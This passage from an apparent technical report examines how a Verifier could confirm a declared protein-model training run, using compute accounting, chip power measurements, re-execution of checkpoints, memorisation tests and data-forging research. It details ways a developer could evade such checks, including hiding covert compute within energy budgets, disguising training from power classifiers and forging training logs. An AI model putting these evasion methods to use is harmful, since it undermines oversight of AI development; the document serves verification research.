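Attention and recomputation could explain only part of the difference. Even if the reported figure included full recomputation and attention over sequences of 2,048 amino acids, one pass would take only about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the figures would imply 1.7 passes. What counts as a token is also slightly unclear, because the *ESM3* supplement lists seven input tracks, including the amino-acid sequence and the structure's coordinates. The published totals average 277 tokens per protein, which suggests roughly one token per amino acid. If the totals combined several tracks, the model would have read fewer positions per pass, and the implied repetition would be greater. The three figures therefore agree only if the developers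 repeated data.

A comparison with the previous model, ESM2, supports the same conclusion. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* states that ESM3 used roughly 25 times as much FLOP and 60 times as much data as ESM2. The largest ESM2 model has 15 billion parameters, so ESM3 is about 6.5 times as large. If "data" meant tokens processed, the computation would have grown almost 400-fold rather than 25-fold. The ratios make sense if "data" means unique data and ESM2 made about 37 passes through a much smaller dataset. This is plausible, since *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* reports that ESM2 saw only about 65 million distinct sequences.

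Protein models are normally trained on repeated data, and there is no reason to suspect that ESM3's developers did anything else. But the same totals would also fit one pass through the 771 billion declared tokens plus another trillion tokens of undeclared data, so the Verifier needs another way to confirm the declared number of passes. ESM Cambrian's published table is a better template for declarations because it lists the batch size, number of steps, total tokens and FLOP.

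ESM3 also shows how much the counting rules can matter. Its training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP is 7% above the MIRI draft's cap, so it would have needed a carve-out. With a single pass through the data, it would have been well below it.

### Measuring the chips

Chip-hours come from the records of the operator's job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. Inspectors can check these records against a count of the chips, because 256 chips cannot supply more than 256 GPU-hours in an hour. The chips also have their own counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, read once a second: processor and memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in and out of the chip. The processor counter measures how much of the time the chip is busy, not how close it comes to its peak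 speed, so it cannot replace an estimate of utilisation.

Network traffic offers another check on the declared size. After each batch, the chips normally exchange and pool their corrections to the weights. For 10 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 20 gigabytes per batch, whatever the data are. Counting the exchanges gives the number of steps, and multiplying that by the declared batch size gives D. The counts can come from the operator's switches or from network taps, which are separate devices that copy the traffic.

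A Prover who controls the software could falsify the counters, or replay old readings while the chip did something else. An external power meter avoids this problem, but energy is a poor measure of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham divide the measured energy E into three parts:

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy used per operation of each kind, and E_0 is the overhead energy. The Verifier observes only the total energy E, while the Prover influences all the other terms.

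The researchers measured the energy used per operation on the A100, the generation of NVIDIA chip before the H100. Each operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. Even when all the numbers were 16-bit, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of differences in the values being multiplied. A run on values that take less energy to multiply therefore leaves spare energy for hidden work. In matched trials, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of what the chip could have done at its published top speed, without exceeding the energy that an honestly declared run could have used.

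Their upper bound on hidden work is 116% of the chip's capacity if the Verifier knows only the energy and the number format. It exceeds 100% because hidden work can use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the bound to 34%, if the Verifier also knows the clock speed of the Prover's chips. No method of checking the clock speed independently is ready for use, and without one the bound stays near 100%. If the hidden work must also resemble one of two language-model configurations they measured, the bound falls to 7.1%, and ruling out the low overhead of a cold chip lowers it to 5.9%.

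The last figure is a share of peak capacity, so it is a larger share of the declared work, potentially up to 15% for a run at 40% utilisation. If the A100 results carry over to H100s, that is about 9 × 10^21 FLOP in the protein example, just below the MIRI reporting threshold. The measurements came from the chips' own energy counters. A meter on the building's supply would include cooling and power conversion, which would add uncertainty.

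### Recognising workloads from their power use

The pattern of power use over time contains information that the total does not. Several teams have trained classifiers to recognise workloads from such patterns. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used labelled jobs from cooperative users of a university cluster. Rahman and Tajdari tested nine types of GPU and 20 families of methods for disguising workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, a close relative of the H100.

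Each of these classifiers learned from labelled examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In their data-centre study, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, and their method tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts.

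| Study | Measurement | Main result | Result for disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | Seven chip sensors, one minute | Up to 93% accuracy across 26 model architectures | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, once a second | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work | 43–87% against the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip, five seconds | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an added rule |
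| Kimpson | Current into one chip, continuous | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power, five minutes | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

Disguising a training run makes it less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28–69%. The disguise that best evaded the simulated facility meter left speed unchanged but needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss in a small experiment. However, the facility method also responds to other loads with a rhythm similar to that of training.

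These detectors are of limited use during a declared run because they would detect training throughout, with or without undeclared data. They are more useful for checking the compute claim. If a Prover books the chips for longer than the protein run needs, a probe could show whether the chips were training anything in the spare days.

Telling protein training from language training is a different problem, and none of the five studies attempted it. Tang and colleagues distinguished some chemistry models from language models, but the two kinds of model had different architectures. A protein model and a language model can run the same program on different tokens, so their power traces may be very similar. Inspectors could in principle use Kimpson's approach to compare the run with a recording of genuine protein training, but he found that it can miss hidden training if the operator runs training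 while inspectors make the reference recording.

### Accounts for a whole company

A balance for one cluster doesn't cover what the Prover does elsewhere. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose accounts for entire AI companies, to verify that a company has moved computing power away from making its models more capable. The company would log each research job with its owner, chip type, time window, GPU-hours, code and datasets. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, classify the jobs by purpose, and estimate idle capacity. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

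Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too easy to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result.

A measurement with a 6% error would reveal that a company had halved its research, but the error could hide a large training run. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the error scales with that total, it is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the MIRI cap. For the 256-chip protein run, a 6% error is only 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A Verifier would therefore do better to put declared runs on a separate cluster with its own accounts.

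The accounts must also cover rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power each developer uses separately from what it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. Dean and Larsen list outside computing power among the loopholes that worry them most. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching developers who split their work to avoid regulation. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching them depends on each cloud provider being able to recognise training on its own chips.

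Even a precise compute balance only limits the amount of undeclared work and cannot identify what that work was. An unexplained 3 × 10^21 FLOP could be training on English text, another partial pass through the proteins, or recomputation that the Prover forgot to report. A perfect match between declared and measured compute does not rule out cheating, because replacing protein tokens with the same number of text tokens leaves the parameter count N and the token count D unchanged.

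## Re-running sampled parts of the training run

Training on English text instead of protein tokens takes the same amount of computation but produces different weights. The Verifier can therefore check the training by re-execution. It loads one of the Prover's checkpoints, repeats the next stretch of training on the declared data, and compares the result with the Prover's next checkpoint. If the two are far apart, the Prover did something other than the declared training in between.

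*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this check for neural networks. It was meant for commercial disputes, where a company might need to prove that it had trained a model somebody later stole, or a client might want to check work it had paid others to do. In this scheme, the Prover keeps a log of the run containing checkpoints at regular intervals, the records in each batch, hashes of those records, and settings such as the step size. The Prover signs the log and publishes a timestamp for it. The Prover can withhold private data until the Verifier asks for a particular batch, because the hash already fixes what that batch contained.

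Verification begins with the starting weights, because the provenance claim depends on them. If the Prover declares a random start, a statistical test compares the weights with the declared random distribution. In trials on two image classifiers, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training updates for one model and a single update for the other, when both models were barely better than guessing. A chatbot's weights would therefore match a random distribution poorly. If the Prover declares that the run began from an older model, Jia and colleagues require a log for that model too, and so on back to a random start.

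The Verifier then chooses a segment, the training between two neighbouring checkpoints, and repeats it. This requires checkpoints larger than the 20 gigabytes given earlier for the protein model, because the Verifier also needs the two running averages that Adam, the usual update rule, keeps for every weight. At four bytes per average, a full checkpoint is 100 gigabytes.

### Setting the tolerance

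With ordinary software, the Verifier's weights will differ slightly from an honest Prover's, for reasons explained below. The test therefore allows some distance between them. If W is the Prover's checkpoint at the end of the segment, W′ the Verifier's result and d a measure of distance, the segment passes when

d(W′, W) ≤ δ.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if every recorded step meets this condition, and suggests that a regulator could act as the Verifier.

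A raw distance between two lists of a billion numbers means little on its own. Jia and colleagues divide it by a reference distance, d_ref, which separates two models that independent parties might have trained on the same data, with different random starts and a different data order:

normalised error = d(W′, W) / d_ref.

An error near 0 means that the Verifier has reproduced the segment, while an error near 1 means that the two sets of weights are no more alike than weights from unrelated runs.

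They measured this error on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 updates. When they restarted from the recorded weights before every update, the largest error was 0.001. When they repeated all 78,000 updates without restarting, it was 0.955, although the starting weights, data order and code were the same. Switching on the software's deterministic settings only reduced this to 0.57. A Verifier therefore has to restart from the Prover's checkpoints often enough to stop small differences from growing, because it cannot expect to get the same model by repeating the whole training from the beginning.

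The tolerance δ must lie above the error of an honest run and below d_ref, which leaves a wide range. If δ is too small, honest Provers fail because their chips round differently. If it is too large, a segment can pass even though the Prover mixed in a few undeclared batches among hundreds, since these may shift the weights only slightly. An upper limit of d_ref makes sense for deciding whether somebody stole a model, but it is far too loose for checking that the Prover used only declared data. A treaty Verifier would have to calibrate δ on trial segments of the declared model, some of them with a little text mixed in.

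The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If an honest Prover has a 1% chance of failing each segment's check, it has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 299 checks. Keeping the overall risk to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 5,800 per segment.

The original scheme also has weaknesses that calibration doesn't fix. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that researchers later forged proofs that the scheme would accept. The original scheme's security analysis concerns cheats who want to use less computation than honest training would take, but a state that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to use more.

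### How many segments to check

Jia and colleagues save effort by re-running only the training segments that changed the weights most, where they expect a forger's errors to be clearest. But undeclared data may not cause unusually large changes, so a Verifier checking exclusivity should also pick segments at random, after the Prover has committed to every checkpoint.

The sampling formula given earlier, p = 1 − (1 − q)^k, holds because each of the k picks misses the false segments with probability 1 − q. A 95% chance of detection requires 59 checks if 5% of the segments are false and 299 if 1% are. If half of the false segments fall within the tolerance and pass, the number of checks in the 1% case rises from 299 to 598.

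If the protein run has 1,000 segments of 1 billion tokens, each takes 42 GPU-hours to repeat. Repeating 59 segments takes about 2,500 GPU-hours, or 6% of the run, and repeating 299 takes about 12,600, or 30%. Cutting the run into 10,000 shorter segments would reduce this compute tenfold, since the number of segments to check would stay the same, but it would raise checkpoint storage from 100 terabytes to a petabyte.

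Random sampling works badly when the cheating is confined to a few segments. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, 59 checks have a 6% chance of finding it and 299 have a 30% chance. For a 95% chance, the Verifier would have to re-run 950 segments. If the same data were spread thinly over the whole run, every segment would be false, and one check would suffice, provided that the tolerance was tight enough to detect so small a difference.

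One false segment is serious if it hides a small but dangerous collection of data, or if it contains far more training than the Prover declared. The 5% discrepancy discussed earlier is large enough to hide 50 billion extra tokens, all of which could fall between two checkpoints. By contrast, a segment that contains the declared amount of training has room for only 1 billion undeclared tokens, or 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft.

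Timing would reveal a segment with many extra tokens. On 256 H100s, a segment run as declared takes about ten minutes, while one with 50 billion extra tokens would take more than eight hours. If the Prover has to publish the hash of each checkpoint as soon as training reaches it, everyone can see the delay. The Verifier should therefore repeat the slowest segments and those with the largest weight changes, and choose the rest at random.

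### Why identical runs give different weights

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every operation. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore affect the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But if the chip adds the last two numbers first, it rounds −65,503 to −65,504, and the total is 0. The paper also reports a short multiplication whose correct answer is 0.002, for which an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returned 0.

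A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide the sum differently and round at different points. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons why results differ between chips. Some hardware rounds once when it multiplies and adds, and some rounds twice. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Rounding differences begin in the last digits and grow because each update builds on the one before, whereas two runs that draw different random numbers diverge at once.

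Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different machines give results that are identical in every bit. Common training software has a setting for determinism. Rival states may need reproducibility, since they might not have the same chips.

### Exact re-execution

If both sides can get bit-identical results, the Verifier can set the tolerance to zero. It can then compare two short hashes instead of two 100-gigabyte files, and it will detect any undeclared data in a checked segment if the data changed the weights at all. Several groups have achieved bit-identical results, with very different amounts of overhead.

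Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute in 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them in these close cases. The auditor needed 20 to 25 corrections per update, but the trainer has to log far more decisions because it cannot tell in advance which ones the auditor will need.

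The size of the log is the main obstacle to using this method on a large run. For GPT-2, the log took 18 megabytes per update of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the protein run's 1 trillion tokens would need 35 petabytes, and a 10-billion-parameter model would need more because it has many more values to round. The slowdown would probably also be worse on modern chips, because an H100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

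*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for such a log by using RepOps, a software library that performs every addition in the same fixed order on all hardware. Gensyn, a company that develops systems for outsourcing AI training to untrusted computers, built the library and has since used it for a complete training run, that of the language model OPEN-1B. Donaghy and colleagues trained this 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 27.8 days. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 updates and a hash for every update. An outsider can repeat any update on a single machine, which does the work of each of the 48 chips in turn.

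Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round during matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training, and wrote a program that gives exactly the same results on an ordinary processor. Their method does not change the Prover's software. The program does not cover the rest of a training run.

| Work | What the researchers reproduced | Hardware | Cost |
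| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training of ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2–1.4 times the training time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | Operations of a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters | One A100 for the timing | About 1.6 times the usual time |
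| Donaghy and colleagues | Any update of OPEN-1B | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 6.8 times the usual time on 8 H100s, 5.2 times on 48 |
| Badash and colleagues | Single matrix multiplications | NVIDIA GPU results, repeated on a processor | No extra work for the Prover |

The two Gensyn figures differ partly because Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with standard software on a single A100, while Donaghy and colleagues compared it with a well-optimised program on H100s. The later figure is the better guide to a large run, but it slightly understates the slowdown because it leaves out the hashing of every update, which the real run included. With hashing, the ordinary program was 6.7 times as fast on 48 chips. Donaghy and colleagues also trained with 8-bit numbers to save time, and their model ended with a loss about 0.2 higher than an ordinary 16-bit version.

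Two parties with the same type of chip may be able to accept less overhead, because they need only determinism. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. It also cites work on running finished models in which fixing the order of addition slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. A treaty could therefore require declared runs to use deterministic software on a type of chip that both sides have. Donaghy and colleagues do not list any Chinese AI chips as supported hardware.

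Exact results would also help provide evidence that others can check. If the Verifier announces a mismatch, the Prover can reply that the Verifier made it up. In *Verde*'s procedure for such disputes, the two sides exchange hashes of their checkpoints to find the first update on which they disagree, and then hashes of the steps within that update to find the first such operation. A referee repeats only that operation and rules against whoever got it wrong. In a treaty, the referee could be a third country with very little computing power. If the operation is a matrix multiplication, the program by Badash and colleagues might let the referee check it without a GPU.

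### Repeating the whole run

Sampling saves computing power, but for narrow runs there may be little need to save it. Repeating the entire protein run takes about 42,000 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The table applies these prices to runs of different sizes, assuming 40% utilisation.

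| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein example, 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 42,000 | $115,000 | $148,000 |
| MIRI cap, 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| Carve-out run, 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| Frontier-scale run, 10^27 FLOP | 700 million | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

Repeating the run in the last row would occupy 80,000 H100s for a year, which is why proposals for monitoring frontier models rely on sampling. Repeating the protein run costs about as much as employing one scientist for a year. A Verifier with its own cluster of 256 H100s could repeat about fifty runs of that size a year. A government could even afford to repeat carve-out runs at ten times the MIRI cap, if there were only a few of them.

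The Verifier would still re-run each segment from the Prover's checkpoint, so that small differences do not accumulate. The segments can run in parallel. Checking all of them removes the risk that sampling misses a false segment, as random checks probably would if only one in 1,000 were false. Unless the two sides can reproduce the same results bit for bit, though, the Verifier must still allow small differences, and small additions may pass.

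For the protein example, repeating the whole run is also cheaper than making it reproducible on any hardware, which would take five times the usual computing time. The Prover would then need 210,000 GPU-hours, or $575,000 at the lower price. It therefore seems best to agree on one type of chip, require deterministic software and repeat the whole run. Repeating the run gives the Verifier access to the data and the weights, which a Prover with trade secrets will accept only in a secure facility, if at all.

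### Code review and undeclared runs

A matching re-run shows that the submitted code turns the committed records into the Prover's weights. If the code contains an undeclared objective or generates some of its own training examples, the re-run will repeat that too and the hashes will still match, so someone has to read the code to find out what it does.

This is harder than spotting obviously foreign code, because honest training code has many oddities. The program for OPEN-1B adds a small extra term to the loss to keep training stable. It also skips five updates whenever the slope of the loss is unusually steep, which happened twice in 80,957 updates. A reviewer has to establish the purpose of every such feature. Jia and colleagues reduce the work by accepting only training methods from a known list, much as the MIRI draft does. The reviewer must also check the libraries that the code calls,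 which could be difficult for RepOps because it is proprietary. The Verifier should also build the program from source and run it on a machine without a network connection, so that the committed records are the only data it can read.

Even a perfect re-run with fully understood code covers only one run. The Prover may have trained a second model on other chips, or on the same chips before or after that run. A full re-run does help check the compute claim, because it measures how many GPU-hours the declared work takes. If the Verifier needs 42,000 GPU-hours and the Prover booked 61,000, the remaining 19,000 need an explanation that the re-run cannot provide.

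Slow, reproducible software makes this gap larger. OPEN-1B used only about 5% of its chips' peak speed. If the protein run took 210,000 GPU-hours with such software and a tenth of that time was unaccounted for, ordinary software at 40% utilisation could perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP in the unaccounted hours, three times the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft.

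## Testing whether checkpoints fit the declared data

Re-executing a segment takes as much computation as training it did, so a Verifier who re-executes only a sample of segments leaves most of the run unexamined. Choi and colleagues developed tests that cover every segment with less computation. They compare the model's loss on different records, which requires no further training and only a small sample of the data. The Verifier can then re-execute only the segments that look suspicious.

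### What a proof of training data requires

Choi and colleagues call the problem proof-of-training-data. Suppose an honest Prover trains on an ordered dataset D* and produces weights W* and a record of the run, which in their scheme is the series of checkpoints. A valid protocol meets two requirements.

1. The Verifier accepts the honest declaration with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁.
2. If a Prover presents W* with any other dataset D ≠ D*, the Verifier rejects the declaration with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, whatever false record the Prover can feasibly compute.

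Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The bound on δ₂ must hold even if the Prover spends more computation on the forgery than on the training.

Taken literally, the second requirement also covers a dataset that differs from D* in a single record, and no sampling method can reliably detect so small a difference. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of correctness. They aim to catch declarations that misstate a substantial share of the data.

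A protocol needs two properties to meet the definition. Faithfulness means that the Verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the declared dataset. Uniqueness, the condition behind the dataset commitment, means that the Prover cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training.

### The memorisation test

The test for faithfulness relies on the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on records it has just trained on than on similar records it has never seen. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a record d by the weights W as

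M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out records) − (loss of W on d).

Held-out records come from the same dataset, but the Prover does not train on them. Suppose a checkpoint of the protein model has an average loss of 2.50 on held-out proteins and 2.47 on the proteins in the latest segment. The average memorisation of that segment is the difference, 0.03. For proteins that training has not reached yet, average memorisation should be about zero.

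The Verifier calculates this average for each segment at several checkpoints. In an honest run, memorisation of a segment should peak at the checkpoint saved right after the model trains on it, then fade as the model trains on other data. If the Prover made up the checkpoints or declared the wrong data order, the peaks will be missing or in the wrong places.

Single records vary a lot, so the Verifier needs a statistical test to decide whether a peak is real. It first calculates how much the memorisation of each record rose during the segment:

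ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1}).

It then finds the median rise for records from the whole dataset. If segment i were unrelated to checkpoint W_i, about half of the segment's records would lie above this median, and the probability of 65 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 0.2%.

A variant of the test estimates how much of a segment the Prover skipped. The Verifier finds the value of ΔM below which only a tenth of the held-out records fall. Records that the model really trained on seldom fall so low, whereas skipped records behave like held-out ones. The ratio

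λ = (share of the segment's records below the value) / (share of held-out records below it)

is therefore an upper limit on the skipped fraction. If 2% of the segment's records fall below the value, λ is 0.2, so the Prover skipped at most about 20% of the segment. A high λ does not prove that the Prover skipped anything, but it gives the Verifier a reason to re-run the segment.

With a 1% sample, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The Verifier computes the loss on the sampled records before and after the segment, and on equally large samples of held-out records and of other training records. Each of these four measurements takes a third as much computation as training on the same records, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%. For the protein run, this is about 560 GPU-hours, or $1,500 at the lower rental price given earlier. The same amount of computation would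 re-run only 13 of the 1,000 segments.

### A seed derived from the dataset

For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues don't let the Prover choose the starting weights or the order of the data. A Prover could otherwise choose convenient starting weights that still pass a statistical check for randomness, like the one in proof-of-learning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues in which the order of the data alone could teach a model behaviour that was absent from the data. A Prover who trained only on declared proteins but chose their order would therefore have some hidden influence over the result.

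Programs draw their "random" numbers from a generator that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand).

H is a cryptographic hash function, and d₁ to d_a are the records. The Prover may choose s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different start. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the data order. The last records in that order become the held-out set, so neither side can choose which records the memorisation test uses for comparison. If the Prover has already published a Merkle root, the root can replace the list of hashes.

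Changing one amino acid in one protein changes the hash of that record, and therefore the seed, all the starting weights and the position of nearly every record in the training order. If the Prover trains on one dataset and later declares another, the checkpoints will not match the starting weights or the order prescribed for the second dataset. The Prover could only keep altering the second dataset in the hope of producing a matching seed, which would take far too long. The Verifier recomputes the seed, compares the first checkpoint with the prescribed weights, and uses the memorisation test to check that the later checkpoints follow the prescribed order.

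This argument assumes that different starting weights lead to different final weights. That is false for simple linear models, which reach the same final weights from any start. Large neural networks have very many equivalent sets of final weights, because rearranging the units within a layer reorders the weights without changing the model's output. Choi and colleagues argue from this that training from a second set of starting weights would almost never produce the same final weights, but they offer only an informal sketch and leave part of it to future work.

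The seed does not prevent a Prover from training on undeclared records between the declared ones, even if the Prover uses the prescribed weights and keeps the declared data in the prescribed order.

### Which false declarations the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, has released the exact order of their training data.

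| False declaration | What it would conceal | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoints from two runs presented as one | The earlier training data of the second run | Caught, because the later checkpoints showed no memory of the declared early segments | Abrupt jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The same jump | Caught, because the peaks were missing | None in the held-out loss, which looked normal |
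| Omitted data | Skipped work, or room for other data | Flagged, except in the smallest model | Re-execution should confirm it |
| Added data | Undeclared training | Missed | Larger change in the weights, and a mismatch on re-execution |

The researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in GPT-2's segments. The limit λ, computed from 1% of the data, separated even the smallest omission from honest training. It was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but worked for the two larger ones. For the largest, λ was about 0.05 in an honest run when checkpoints were 5,000 updates apart, so the Verifier could not rule out that the Prover had skipped 5% of the data and trained on something else instead.

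That margin is below the MIRI reporting threshold in the protein run, but it is five times the threshold in a run at the draft's cap. Larger runs therefore need more frequent checkpoints or more re-execution.

### Undeclared additions

A model trained on every declared protein and also on English text still memorises the proteins, so memorisation of each protein segment peaks at that segment's own checkpoint. The Verifier also has no list of undeclared text to test.

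Choi and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2. They added data to a single segment of training, either the first, the tenth or the last. The addition was either more web text, equal to 50% of the segment, or GitHub code, equal to 5% of the segment (about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run). The memorisation test showed no difference from honest training in either case. Re-running the affected segment exposed both additions, because the resulting weights differed from the Prover's checkpoint much more than repeated honest runs differ from each other. Re-running also exposed an addition of about 3% to one training segment of the smallest Pythia model.

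These results only help if the Verifier re-runs the right segment. Extra training usually moves the weights further, so a large addition to one segment makes the distance between its two checkpoints unusually long. An addition to every segment produces no outlier, but re-running any segment would expose it. A modest addition to a few segments can escape both checks. Leaving out as much declared data as was added keeps the distances normal, so the Verifier also needs the omission test. Choi and colleagues add that a falsely reported step size might hide a large change in the weights, but they have not tested whether this is practical.

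Suppose the Prover added 5% more data to each of three segments of the protein run. The 150 million extra tokens would equal about a thousand books of text, and re-running 59 random segments would have only a one-in-six chance of including an affected one. Training on the extra tokens would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, a thousandth of the MIRI reporting threshold, so they would matter only if the text were dangerous in itself. An addition that reached the threshold would take up a sixth of the run. If the GPT-2 results hold for larger models, the Prover could not hide that much in small portions.

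*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent scheme that checks individual updates instead of whole segments. A recording program runs alongside the training software and, for every update, signs a record of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays a random 1% of the updates as they happen, so nobody has to store thousands of full checkpoints. The "after" fingerprint in each record must match the "before" fingerprint in the next, which makes it hard to change the weights between updates. For a 2-billion-parameter language model, the scheme added at most 19% to training time and at most 11% to memory use.

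Liu and Sharma compared their scheme with the tests of Choi and colleagues and also found that a statistical check could not reliably detect additions. Their scheme detected additions, omissions and replacements almost every time, at quantities that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They spread the false data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to detect, but checking single updates should also help with concentrated additions. If the protein run used batches of 1 million tokens, the 150 million extra tokens would fill 150 updates. If each update had a 1% chance of being replayed, the scheme would have a 1 − 0.99^150, or 78%, chance of catching at least one of them.

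The weak point for a treaty is the recording program, which runs on the Prover's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for their intended users, researchers competing on a public leaderboard. A rival state has far more resources to reverse-engineer the program, so a Verifier would want it to run on hardware that both sides control.

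### Whether different datasets can give the same weights

Even re-execution proves little about the data if the Prover can find other records that produce the same update. Researchers have debated this possibility, known as data forging, since 2021. The debate began with privacy laws that let people withdraw their data, because a company could claim to have retrained a model without somebody's record and support the claim with a false training log.

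Thudi and colleagues proved that different datasets can lead to almost identical weights. Each update uses the average slope of the loss over a batch of records, and the averages of large random batches resemble each other. If σ² is the variance of the update across single records and b the number of records in a batch, the probability that a batch's average update differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most

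σ² / (b ε²).

For any tolerance ε, a large enough batch makes this probability as small as the Prover likes. In an experiment on a small classifier of handwritten digits, they replaced batches containing a particular record with batches without it. The resulting weights were less than 10⁻⁴ from the originals, and only about 10⁻⁶ away with 1,000 records per batch. They concluded that a training log alone cannot prove that a record was absent.

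Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether such differences could pass as honest rounding errors. They repeated the training updates of four small models and measured how much the results varied. For a similar digit classifier with batches of 1,000, the variation was about 10⁻⁸ on one type of GPU and 10⁻⁷ between two types. If the two set-ups are comparable, the errors in the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues were ten to a hundred times too large to go unnoticed.

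The margin depends on how much of a batch the Prover has to replace. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every record, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest variation with 32-bit numbers and about 100 times with bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format. When they replaced one record in a batch of 100 and used bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest variation. Forging is therefore most plausible when the Prover replaces a single record in low-precision training.

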